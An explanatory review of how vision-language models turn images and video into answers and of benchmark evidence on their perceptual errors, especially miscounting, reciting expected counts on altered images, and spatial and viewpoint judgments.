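# Confident perceptual errors in multimodal AI models, and whether correction fixes them

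## How a multimodal model turns a picture or video into a judgment

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in pictures, video or sound as well as text. The best-studied kind, the vision-language model (VLM), takes images or video frames with a written question and answers in words. VLMs can explain a physics diagram or summarise an hour of footage, but they still misjudge some things that a person sees easily, such as the number of objects, their positions and how long something lasted.

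In the guide *Best practices for using vision with Claude*, Albert (2024) gave Anthropic's model Claude a photograph of nine dogs and asked how many there were. Claude answered ten. It hedged about the breeds ("I can't say for certain") but not about the number. Albert then wrote a longer prompt that described the model as an expert at counting and asked it to go through the picture step by step, and it answered nine. This was one photograph, tested in May 2024, but Anthropic still warns in *Vision*, its current documentation for Claude, that counts may be imprecise, especially with many small objects. OpenAI gives a similar warning for its own models.

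The model's error was answering ten instead of nine. Its confidence is how certain the answer sounds, or how probable the model's own calculations make it. Here it stated "10" flatly but hedged about the breeds. Its response to correction is what it does once somebody tells it that the answer is wrong. Albert's second prompt doesn't test this, because it started a new conversation and never mentioned the ten. Error, confidence and response to correction can vary independently. A model may miscount and signal doubt, or miscount with full confidence and then fix the mistake as soon as a user points it out.

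### From picture to answer

Software cuts the picture into small squares called patches. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels and Anthropic 28 × 28, so a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 patches for an OpenAI model. The software may shrink large pictures before cutting them. Recent Claude models accept at most 4,784 patches, and a 4K image (3,840 × 2,160 pixels) is shrunk to 2,576 × 1,449, which cuts the width of every object in it by a third. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps the original size by default, up to 30,000 patches, but its "high" setting allows at most 2,500. The same model may therefore receive more or less detail from the same photograph, depending on the setting.

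A neural network called the vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers) that describe their content. A smaller network projects these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In the model described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this second network also merges each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring vectors into one "visual token". *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes the same arrangement with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so each token represents a square of 32 × 32 pixels.

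The visual tokens then join the words of the question in the language model's input. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes them, in an earlier Qwen model, as sitting there "like the embedding of any other token". The language model uses the combined input to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one piece, adds it to the input and repeats until the answer is complete.

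The model generates the word "10" the same way it generates "grassy", as a likely continuation. It doesn't have to list the dogs and add them up. The likelihood depends on both the picture and the model's prior, meaning what training made likely before the model received the picture. The prior usually helps, since most dogs have four legs, but it does harm when the picture is unusual. Researchers exploit this by altering images, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg.

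According to *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026), open models of around 8 billion parameters have converged on a design that combines an encoder, a connector and a language model. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, to preserve detail that the encoder's last layer may have lost. Some designs have no separate encoder, but they have so far scored lower. In a comparison in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a model without one averaged 39.0% on image questions, against 44.4% for a model with an encoder trained from scratch. The gap was wider on document images (18.0% against 35.6%).

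### Video as a series of stills

For video, most systems pick out still frames and treat each as a picture. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models receive one frame per second by default, with a timestamp for every second, and each frame takes up 258 tokens, or 66 at low resolution. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate. A hand signal that starts and ends between two frames is missing from the visual input entirely, so the model can't recover it by reasoning.

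Sampling also limits how precisely the frames can show how long something lasted. If something is visible in *n* consecutive frames at one frame per second, it lasted between *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 seconds. Something visible in two frames could have lasted anywhere from one to three seconds. Many open models sample far more coarsely. According to *LLaVA-OneVision-2*, most of them reduce a clip to between 8 and 32 evenly spaced frames, whatever its length. In a ten-minute clip, 32 frames are about 19 seconds apart.

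The model also needs the time of each frame. Qwen3-VL receives it as a text label, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. Its predecessor encoded time in the numbers that mark each token's position, but the Qwen Team found that these became too large and sparse in long videos. Cosmos 3 also uses text labels, as does Molmo2, one of the models that *WIRE* (2026) reviews. For these models, answering a question about duration largely means choosing which two labels to subtract.

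These settings can change. Developers can ask Gemini for a higher frame rate, and some recent Gemini models have an "agentic" mode in which the model requests the stretches of video it needs and adjusts the frame rate as it works. TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation, lists this mode in its entry for 1 September 2026. Google reports that the mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens and gives about 7% higher quality on long videos, but still recommends the fixed rate for short clips where every frame matters. A test result for Gemini on video therefore applies to the sampling setting used, which in older tests was mostly the fixed rate.

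### Which errors are perceptual

A perceptual judgment is an answer that a person can get directly from the image, video or sound, without special knowledge or long reasoning. A perceptual error is a mistake in such a judgment. If Claude had called one of the nine dogs an Australian Shepherd when it was a Border Collie, that could easily be an error of knowledge, in which Claude registered every visible feature correctly but matched them to the wrong breed. If a model finds four dogs on the left and five on the right and adds them up to ten, it has made an error of reasoning. If the tail of another dog shows at the edge of the photograph, the question is ambiguous, and nine and ten are both defensible answers.

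Sorting mistakes into these classes afterwards is difficult. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 1,997 worked solutions to problems with pictures, then asked models and human experts whether it was an error of perception, knowledge or reasoning, or a misunderstood question. The human experts got between 76% and 90% right. The best of the twelve models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 67%. Final answers don't reliably reveal perception errors either, because a model can misread a picture and still answer correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu found perception errors in 29% of a leading model's correct answers.

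One way round this is to replace the picture with a written description. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on physics and geometry problems, both with diagrams and with descriptions written by a person in their place. If a model fails with the diagram but succeeds with the description, reading the diagram was probably the obstacle. With descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick only 7%, which suggests that Llama had more trouble with the physics than with the diagrams. These are older models, and 61% is probably too high an estimate of purely visual failures. The paper counts recognising the physical principle in a diagram as perception, which goes well beyond seeing, and a model would solve some failed problems on a second attempt even with the diagram.

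A low score on a reasoning test may also reflect errors in perception. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) found that 86.4% of a model's errors on Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles meant to measure abstract reasoning, came from perception.

### HumanSightBench

The alternative is to rule out the other explanations before any model gets the question. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, did this for 2,876 short questions about single images, published in November 2026. Each question had to pass five gates:

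1. The wording is clear.
2. There is only one right answer.
3. The image alone supports that answer.
4. Ordinary people can solve it.
5. Nobody can get the answer from the text without the image.

For the fourth gate, three adults who had not seen any model's output answered each question independently. They had 60 seconds per question and could zoom but not edit the image. All three had to give the verified answer, though a further review could keep a question if one of them had made a careless mistake. The first two gates deal with ambiguity, the third with outside knowledge, and the time limit with long reasoning. The fifth catches questions a model could answer from its prior.

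Eight models then answered every question three times. The score is pass@3, the share of questions that a model got right in at least one of its three tries. GPT-6 Astra did best with 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%; the weakest model, GLM-4.6V, reached 24.0%. The best score in each category varies a lot:

| Category | Questions | Best pass@3 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding (counting, abstract concepts) | 164 | 31.7% | GPT-6 Astra |
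| Reading text | 1,318 | 62.7% | Qwen-3.8-Max |
| Understanding space | 172 | 65.1% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Visual tracking | 118 | 66.9% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Semantic recognition | 201 | 70.1% | Qwen-3.8-Max |
| Shapes and charts | 722 | 82.5% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 181 | 83.4% | GPT-6 Astra |

Scores on counting questions alone are lower than scores for their category as a whole, and the best is 27.5%. GPT-6 Astra, however, solved 84% of the line-tracing questions, though there are only 25 of them.

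Pass@3 is a generous measure, because it counts a question as solved if any of three tries is right, while a person who asks once gets one try. A solved question had one, two or three right answers out of three, and an unsolved question had none, so the average accuracy of a single try must lie between a third of the pass@3 score and the full score. That range is 21.9% to 65.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and 9.2% to 27.5% for the best counting score. Pass@3 is especially generous when there are few possible answers. With five options, three random guesses include the right one 49% of the time. The scores also can't be compared directly with those in *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested simple visual skills and reported the average over three tries (49.7% for the best model in January 2026, against 94.1% for adults).

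After the five gates, Su and colleagues removed the questions that models already found easy. GPT-6 Astra therefore failed 34.4% of a set selected to be hard for models, and **this is not its error rate on ordinary pictures**. Readers can't calculate that rate from the 34.4% either, because Su and colleagues do not state which models they used for screening, what threshold they set or how many questions they removed. People solve essentially everything in the set because it contains only questions that three people solved, so there is no measured human score to compare with.

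Su and colleagues say the gates do not prove that the remaining errors are perceptual. A model may still misunderstand a clear question or reason badly about what it has perceived correctly. The language model that graded the answers may also have made mistakes, and nobody audited its grading. Still, because the questions are so short and well checked, misperception is the most plausible explanation for most of the failures, though it is unproven for any single one.

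Su and colleagues print wrong answers that four models gave in an earlier round of testing. These illustrate four types of failure but don't show how common each is. The types include "prior substitution", in which the model reports what it would expect to see instead of what is in the picture. For example, a comic-book bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto", and all four models read "grito", Spanish for "shout". In "orientation collapse", a cartoon fox faces the viewer but looks to the left, and the models answer that it is looking at the viewer. In "Gestalt integration failure", the model recognizes the parts of an image but not the whole, as when a panda hidden in zigzag stripes is mistaken for a cat, a tiger or a fox.

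The last type is "pseudo-measurement". Asked how many rings in an image had the same colour as a marked one, the models described counting procedures, with coordinates, but their totals bore little relation to the picture. The right answer was 106. GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries, and Kimi K2.6 gave 20, 18 and 16. The question seems to conflict with the set's rules, which excluded anything that needs extensive manual counting. A user who asked more than once could at least see that the totals varied. On the fox and misspelled-word questions, all four models gave the same wrong answer on every try, so asking again would not have exposed the error.

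## Counting: miscounting and reciting the expected number

To count a dog's legs in a photograph, a model has to pick out each leg and add them up. It may miscount by mistaking the tail for a leg, counting one leg twice or overlooking a leg behind another. A model can also recite the expected number, answering "four" without counting because dogs have four legs. Reciting gives the right answer for an ordinary dog, so testing only on ordinary dogs doesn't show whether a model is counting or reciting.

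Researchers separate miscounting from reciting with counterfactual images, which are altered so that the correct count differs from the one the model expects. If a model answers that a five-legged dog has six legs, it has miscounted. If it answers four, it has probably recited the usual number, though it may have counted and missed a leg. A large set of answers can give better evidence of reciting than a single one, if the wrong answers match the expected number much more often than the numbers around it.

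### Five-legged animals and four-striped shoes

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, built such a set from 1,392 images in seven domains. They made the animals and logos with image generators and the rest with code, and people threw out any generated picture that was poor or debatable. They tested five models from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini are thinking models, trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

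First, the models had to identify the subjects of 66 unaltered pictures and answer the standard question about each, such as how many legs a normal puma has. All five scored 100%. This shows that they knew the subjects but not that they can count, because a model that only recited the expected numbers would also have scored 100%.

Vo and colleagues asked neutral questions about the counterfactual images, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", and fixed in advance the answer that common knowledge would suggest for each. The **bias rate** is the share of a model's answers that match this expected answer. For example, the Adidas logo has three stripes, and one of the altered pictures shows a shoe with four. If a model is asked how many white stripes are visible, "four" is correct, "three" is biased, and "five" is wrong but not biased. On this picture o3 answered four and the other four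 models answered three, so the accuracy was 20% and the bias rate 80%.

The averages over all five models look like this:

| Domain | Alteration | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Shoe and car logos | Changed stripes, circles, points or curves | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or less | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
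| Game boards | One row or column more or less | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Half of them changed so that the answer flips | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| **Mean** | | **17.05%** | **75.70%** |

That leaves 7.25% of answers that were wrong in some other way, so about nine in ten wrong answers were the expected one.

If anything, the mean overstates how well the models count, because it includes illusion questions, such as whether two lines are parallel. Guessing gets half of these yes/no questions right, and half of the illusion pictures are unaltered originals. Without the illusions, mean accuracy drops to 11.4% and the bias rate rises to 80.1%.

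The models could have answered four for the animals because they missed the fifth leg, but overlooking objects can't explain the chess results. One picture shows a chessboard with 31 pieces, one fewer than at the start of a game, and all five models answered 32. A model that overlooked pieces would have answered 30 or fewer.

Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids for the test, so no model could have learned in training how many circles a cell should have. The expected number comes instead from the neighbouring cells. The models still gave that number 43.45% of the time, but with a weaker expectation to rely on, they miscounted more. They gave other wrong numbers 34% of the time, far more often than in the domains with familiar subjects.

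Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models got 25.11% of these right on the counterfactual images. The correct answers to some of these questions are debatable. All five models said the four-striped shoe had an Adidas logo, including o3, which had counted the stripes correctly. Vo and colleagues scored this as an error, but plenty of people would also call it an Adidas logo with an extra stripe.

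Asking again didn't help much. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on every question, the most frequent answer made up 93% of the total. Even if a question counts as solved when any of the five tries is right, the two models solved only 26.55%. (Asking a model to double-check its answer gained less than three points.)

The models did not lack detail either. Tripling the size of the pictures, from 384 to 1,152 pixels on the longer side, raised mean accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%, and in a small open model a simple classifier could recover the leg count from the vision encoder's output. Adding a caption that named the subject, such as "Adidas", at the top of the picture lowered accuracy by 4.49 points, as one would expect if the models were answering from what they had learned about the subject in training.

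### Removing the background

To find out what triggers the reciting, Vo and colleagues removed the background from every picture and asked the same questions. They cut out the animals and logos with a segmentation program, which finds an object's outline, and redrew the other pictures so they no longer resembled the familiar originals. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

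The paper concludes that the background makes the biased answer more likely. But for the animals, the experiment cropped the picture as well as removing the background, so the model also lost some of the evidence that the animal was a puma. The experiment supports the claim that models recite the expected number less often when the subject is harder to recognise.

The bias rate fell by 41 points, but accuracy rose by only 21, because other wrong answers grew from 7% to 27% of the total. These are net figures and don't track individual pictures, but they suggest that **about half of the reciting had been hiding an inability to count**, which remained when the reciting stopped.

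### How people do on the same pictures

Vo and colleagues tested 78 people on the animal pictures. Each person saw five normal and five altered animals for a fixed time, then had unlimited time to answer.

| Viewing time | Accuracy on altered animals | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 93.75% | 5.00% |
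| Five models (no time limit) | 2.12% | 94.14% |

People also give the expected number when they see a picture only briefly, but they almost stop doing so when they have two seconds to look. The animal pictures, at least, are therefore not ambiguous. The study has no human scores for the other six domains. The participants were young and well educated (82% had at least a bachelor's degree), though there is no obvious reason this would affect how well they count legs.

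### Which models recite more

Larger models were not consistently more accurate. Among the open models, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL got 16.62% right, while the 72-billion-parameter version got 13.87% and had a bias rate 15 percentage points higher. Vo and colleagues suggest that larger models have memorised more facts and so have more to recite. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from only two sizes each of two model families. In the other family, Pixtral, the larger model had a higher bias rate but also slightly higher accuracy.

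Training for the task helped a great deal with the altered animals, but not with counting in general. Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters that marks the location of every object it counts, got 74.36% of the animals right and none of the patterned grids.

Among the newer models in the study, Grok-4 scored 17.71% and GPT-5 scored 30.72%. Much of GPT-5's gain came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, compared with 4.76% on animals.

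*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a second benchmark, PriVE-Bench, which pairs original pictures with altered versions. Its counting part has 256 altered pictures, made from 178 originals, and includes questions such as how many wings a bird has. GPT-5 answered 93.2% of the questions correctly on the originals but only 15.1% on the altered versions, where it gave the expected answer 84.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.1% to 19.5%. Gemma-3-12B did best of the models on the altered pictures, with 36.8%, but worst on the originals, with 54.0%.

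This is a harsher test than the previous one. The prompts remind the model of the usual number before asking the question, and Sun and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to the provider's minimum. The 15.1% is therefore GPT-5's score when primed with the wrong answer and given little chance to think. Still, under the same conditions, GPT-5 got 85.1% right on altered attributes of common objects, such as their colour.

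Sun and colleagues also showed the models both versions side by side and asked them to compare the two. GPT-5's counting accuracy rose only to 26.7%, even though the comparison should make an extra wing hard to miss.

### Large numbers, crowds and hidden objects

There is no usual number of people in a photograph of a crowd for a model to recite, so when a model gives the wrong count, it has miscounted or guessed.

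*UNICBench*, by Rong, Han and colleagues, tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 on counting things in 5,300 images, many of them from datasets of crowds, trees, fish and parked cars. The models gave the exact number in only 8.9% to 21.9% of cases. Their errors were larger when there was more to count. GPT-5 missed by 2.5 on average when the true count was between 1 and 10, by 11.0 when it was between 11 and 100, and by 312.4 when it was over 100.

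A few wild answers account for much of GPT-5's average error of 2.5 on counts of ten or less. Its squared errors in that group average about 210, which is only possible if some answers were off by dozens. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning here. An exact match is a strict standard for a crowd of 350, where most people would be happy with an estimate, but even within a tolerance of 20%, GPT-5 got only 48.3% right.

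Rong and colleagues offer several explanations. Training rewards models for describing pictures and rarely for locating every object. Cutting an image into patches squeezes small, tightly packed objects together, so the model may lose some or count them twice. Models that are uncertain also tend to answer with a round number. These explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them separately.

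A later benchmark, by Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026), in *HoloCount*, gives each difficulty its own set of questions. It has 2,480 questions in 20 sets, and the system prompt tells the model to answer with a single whole number. The scores of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, show how much the difficulties differ:

| What the model has to count | Questions | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, up to 20 | 182 | 90.7% |
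| Objects that aren't there (the answer is zero) | 250 | 90.4% |
| Objects seen from the air | 109 | 78.0% |
| Heavily overlapping objects | 103 | 65.0% |
| Objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels | 101 | 60.4% |
| Parts of counterfactual objects, such as a three-legged cat | 163 | 46.6% |
| Densely scattered symbols | 100 | 5.0% |

In models such as Qwen3-VL, a single visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels, so several objects smaller than that can end up in the same token. This fits the explanation about patches.

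Deng and colleagues made the dense pictures with a script that scattered symbols over a blank canvas, because they found real crowd photographs too ambiguous to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 49.0% exact answers. It was off by about 10 on average, and 79% of its answers were within 5% of the truth. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got none exactly right and was off by 33.

Switching on thinking mode, which makes the model reason for longer, raised the overall score by 10.6 to 15.4 points across six sizes of Qwen3.5. Some of that gain is probably not perceptual, since the benchmark also includes questions that require subtraction, such as how many more apples than oranges there are.

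### What current models get right

The best models now count objects in ordinary photographs well. In Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), updated on 19 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 92.8% right with high reasoning effort, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon got 92.3% with low effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol got 88.3% with low effort and 90.1% with high. Roboflow sells computer-vision software and publishes the benchmark on its own website.

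The scores move in steps of about 1.35 points, which suggests that the benchmark contains only about 74 images. If so, Claude Fable 5.2 got five or six of them wrong, and the gap between it and Gemini 4 Neon is less than one image. The order of the top models is therefore not good evidence that one is better than another.

The published sample questions resemble ones a business would ask: how many capsules remain in a blister pack (22), how many workers are on the reinforcing steel in a pit (8), how many screws are in a labelled bin (6). Most of these have no well-known answer, so reciting an expected number would rarely work. The 92% is therefore decent evidence that miscounting has become uncommon when up to about two dozen objects are in plain view. The best counting score in HumanSightBench was 27.5%, but that benchmark left out the questions that models found easy, so the two results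 are compatible.

It is harder to say whether the reciting has gone away. Batra (2025), in *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, reported that the model got all four home-made counterfactual drawings right, including a six-legged cat and an American flag with seven stripes. But the drawings were crude, made of ellipses and lines, and the picture of the cat had "Count carefully!" written on it in red. The chessboard had five round counters on it, which doesn't look enough like the start of a game to prompt the expected answer of 32. The background experiment showed that models recite less when the subject is hard to recognise, so success on such drawings is weak evidence about photographs.

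Deng and colleagues provide better evidence, because their counterfactual images are photorealistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 73.6%, ahead of models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3 Flash scored 69.9%, and many older models scored between 20% and 40%. Both Gemini 3 scores are far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2025 scores of 0% on the altered animals and 2% on the altered logos.

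Some of that difference probably comes from the test. Deng and colleagues changed the usual number by up to three, while the altered animals from 2025 always had exactly one extra leg, and a cat with seven legs is harder to mistake for a normal cat than one with five. A Gemini image generator also drew the pictures, which might favour Gemini models, although Vo and colleagues looked for such an advantage in their own test and didn't find one. The benchmark doesn't report a bias rate, so we can't tell how many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's remaining errors were recited.

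Deng and colleagues infer that Gemini's architecture gives priority to what is in the image, but their own results make this hard to accept. A model that reliably put the image first would answer zero when asked to count objects that weren't in the picture, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% on these questions, the lowest of all the models.

On the same questions, the error rate for everyday objects fell from 19.2% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 9.3% with the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while the error rate for counterfactual images fell only from 63.2% to 53.4%. The two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, but in this family the ability to count has improved faster than the ability to resist the expected answer. Deng and colleagues didn't test Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2, and these models' high scores on Roboflow's photographs can't show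 whether they would notice a fifth leg.

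## Spatial judgments: position, distance, size and viewpoint

Spatial judgments concern where things are. They come in five kinds, and models do much better on some than on others. Imagine a photograph of a living room with a lamp and a sofa:

- **Relation:** the lamp is to the left of the sofa.
- **Depth order:** the lamp is nearer to the camera than the sofa.
- **Distance and size:** the lamp stands 2 metres from the sofa and is 1.5 metres tall.
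- **Viewpoint:** for somebody who sits on the sofa and faces the camera, the lamp is on the right.
- **Tracking:** in a video of the same room, somebody hides a key under one of three cups and shuffles them, and the key ends up under the middle cup.

People see relation and depth order at a glance. Viewpoint and tracking take a moment's thought, but most people get them right. Distance in metres is different because people are poor at it too, so a model that gives 2.6 metres for a true distance of 2.0 hasn't necessarily missed something a person would see. (The same goes for visual illusions, which mislead people as well.)

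### Relation and depth

Early VLMs did about as well as guessing on basic directions such as left and right. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (Imran and Lee, 2026), which checks spatial answers against the objects' coordinates, reports 49% accuracy for CLIP and 54% for BLIP-2.

Current models mostly get such questions right. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) includes a test of 500 questions about 20 scenes, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8% for relative position, 91.6% for depth and 97.6% for height. Each category has only about 83 questions, so 92.8% means six wrong answers. There is no human score for comparison, so those six could reflect mistakes by the model or flaws in the questions.

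Models make more errors on BLINK, a benchmark of classic vision problems. *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on BLINK's spatial questions. GPT-6 Astra got 83.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 got 84.8%, and Tencent's Hy4 did best with 91.3%. People score 95.7% on BLINK as a whole. Some of the spatial questions require combining several pictures of one scene, so the models' errors aren't all simple confusions of left and right.

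### Distance and size in metres

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, the best-known test of measurement. It has about 5,000 questions on 288 videos of real indoor spaces, divided into eight tasks. Three ask for a measurement: the distance between two objects, the size of an object or the area of a room. The other five ask how many objects there are, which of several objects is closest to another, in which direction something lies, how to get from one place to another, and in what order things appeared.

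Marking a measurement simply right or wrong would make little sense, since hardly anybody would say exactly 2.0 metres. VSI-Bench therefore uses **mean relative accuracy**, which has become the usual score for numerical answers. It starts from the relative error:

relative error = |answer − true value| ÷ true value

It then compares this error with ten limits, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five percentage points. (The paper's formula gets these limits by subtracting thresholds of 0.50 to 0.95 from 1.) The score is the share of the limits that the error stays below.

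Suppose the true distance is 2.0 metres and the model says 2.6. The relative error is 0.6 ÷ 2.0, or 30%. That is below 50%, 45%, 40% and 35%, but not below 30%, so the answer passes four of the ten limits and scores 0.4. An answer less than 5% off scores 1. An answer off by 50% or more scores 0, so 3 metres and 30 metres would get the same score.

Because the score is based on relative error, the same 60-centimetre error lowers the score less over a longer distance. If the true distance were 6 metres, an answer of 6.6 would score 0.8. A test with longer distances can therefore produce higher scores even if the models are no better at judging distance.

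Yang and colleagues gave 400 of the questions to people, who averaged 79%, about 33 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model of 2024. People scored between 94% and 100% on every task except the three measurement tasks, so they must have averaged only about 44% to 54% on those three to bring the overall average down to 79%.

Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, averages 53% on the same three tasks, based on scores in *ReVSI* (2026). On this test, models are about as good as people at making estimates in metres. They remain far behind on direction, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.8% and people scored at least 94%.

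*ReVSI* also found that many of VSI-Bench's reference answers are wrong. VSI-Bench took them from 3D scans of the rooms, which missed some objects plainly visible in the videos and got the sizes of others wrong. The questions were also written for models that receive the whole video. If a model gets fewer than 32 frames, as many models do, some of the objects in the questions never appear.

The rebuilt benchmark covers 381 scenes. Its makers measured the objects again by hand, checked every question and wrote separate versions for different numbers of frames. The "same answer" column shows the score for always giving the most common answer to that type of question:

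| Task | Same answer | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two objects | 40.1 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| Size of an object | 17.4 | 73.9 | 79.3 |
| Area of a room | 20.9 | 63.0 | 51.9 |
| Which object is nearest or farthest | 25.8 | 48.4 | 68.1 |
| Direction of an object | 31.9 | 34.9 | 56.0 |
| Planning a route | 30.2 | 38.2 | 56.4 |

GPT-5.2 barely beat a baseline that gives the same answer every time on distance and direction. Both models did best on object size, but prior knowledge also helps most there, since a model can roughly estimate a fridge's height without using the image.

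*ReVSI* tested this by replacing the videos with black frames. The open model InternVL3.5-38B still scored 48.6 on object size, compared with 70.2 on the real videos, despite a prompt to answer from visual evidence. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.3 on the black frames and 68.6 on the real videos. Much of InternVL's score therefore doesn't depend on the video, and a test using only real videos wouldn't reveal this difference between the models.

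A second check removed every frame that showed a certain kind of object and then asked how many of those objects there were. People always answered zero, while GPT-5.2 did so 74.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%. The best of six models with extra training on spatial questions answered zero only 8.1% of the time.

High scores on the original VSI-Bench are therefore hard to interpret. *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 72.3 for a spatially trained model with 10 billion parameters, close to the human score of 79. But an earlier spatially trained model, Cambrian-S-7B, fell from 67.5 on VSI-Bench to 49.1 on the rebuilt version, and from 71.1 to 37.1 on questions about which object is nearest or farthest. *ReVSI* attributes such drops to training data that is produced in the same way as VSI-Bench and shares its mistakes and answer patterns (the answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions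 is "2"). SpatialMind may have avoided this problem, but we can't tell from its score on the original benchmark.

### The view from another position

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-5 was at or near the top on all of VSI-Bench's measures but still did worse than people at taking another perspective. In Fu and colleagues' example of this skill, a person who has seen two photographs of a room, one facing the window and one facing the door, can imagine standing by the sofa and facing the shelf, with the window on the left.

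Two benchmarks tested the leading models' spatial judgment at low reasoning effort. MindCube-Tiny has 1,050 questions that require combining several pictures of a scene. ViewSpatial tests whether a model can locate things from the viewpoint of the camera or of a person in the scene. GPT-6 Astra scored 84.2% on MindCube-Tiny and 57.0% on ViewSpatial, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.9% and 56.0%. None of the six leading models reached 58% on ViewSpatial. There are no human scores for comparison.

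Imagining another viewpoint can't be the only difficulty in ViewSpatial. GPT-6 Astra did worse on questions from the camera's position (53.2%) than on those from a person's position (60.6%), and four of the other five models showed the same pattern.

Fu and colleagues asked small open models questions about single pictures from a viewpoint other than the camera's, and trained a decoder to read the objects' positions from the models' internal activations. When they rotated the decoded scene to the new viewpoint, it gave the right spatial relation for 95.1% of the questions. When they decoded the relation from that viewpoint directly from the activations, it was right for only 33.4% to 47.2%, depending on when in the model's answer they read it. These models had encoded where the objects were but mostly failed to rotate the scene. Whether this also holds for GPT-6 Astra is unknown, because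 outsiders can't read its activations.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain 163 of its wrong answers on VSI-Bench, and attributed about 71% of them to faulty spatial reasoning, such as confusing the camera's left with the left of somebody in the room. Few came from failing to recognise an object. This is weaker evidence than the decoder, because a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Asking Gemini to think step by step lowered its average score by about 4%. But having it first place the objects on a 10 × 10 grid raised its accuracy on the question of which object is closest from 46% to 56%, and giving it the correct grid raised this to 66%.

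Models can also do well in three dimensions when they can act and observe the result. *SpaceAct* (2026) tested ten models on 44 such tasks, with one run per task and up to 100 turns per run. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2%, GPT-6 Astra 84.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%, while the other seven models averaged 25.6%. The tasks also require planning, so the weak models' failures aren't necessarily spatial, but the two best models could hardly have solved so many without working out the layout.

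### BabyVision: hidden blocks and tangled lines

Chen and colleagues' BabyVision takes its 388 questions from the kind of puzzle found in books for children under 12. The best model in January 2026, with 49.7% against the adults' 94.1%, was Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The spatial and line-tracing puzzles were among the hardest for it:

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
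| Counting stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Choosing how an object looks from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Paper folding | 95.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Connecting the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Observing lines | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |

Block counting is harder than ordinary counting because some blocks are hidden behind or beneath others, and the solver has to infer them from the shape of the pile. No model scored above 20.5%.

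In the line puzzles, the solver has to follow one line through a tangle. In an example from Chen and colleagues, lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini matched the newspaper to the right bin but swapped the other two, apparently because it switched to a different line where they crossed. It still scored 83.3% on observing lines, but there are probably only nine questions of this type, since the scores move in steps of a ninth.

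Chen and colleagues think models lose detail because they turn shapes into words. People can compare two outlines directly, whereas Gemini's written reasoning describes one option as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck". This explanation fits the examples, but the experiment doesn't test it.

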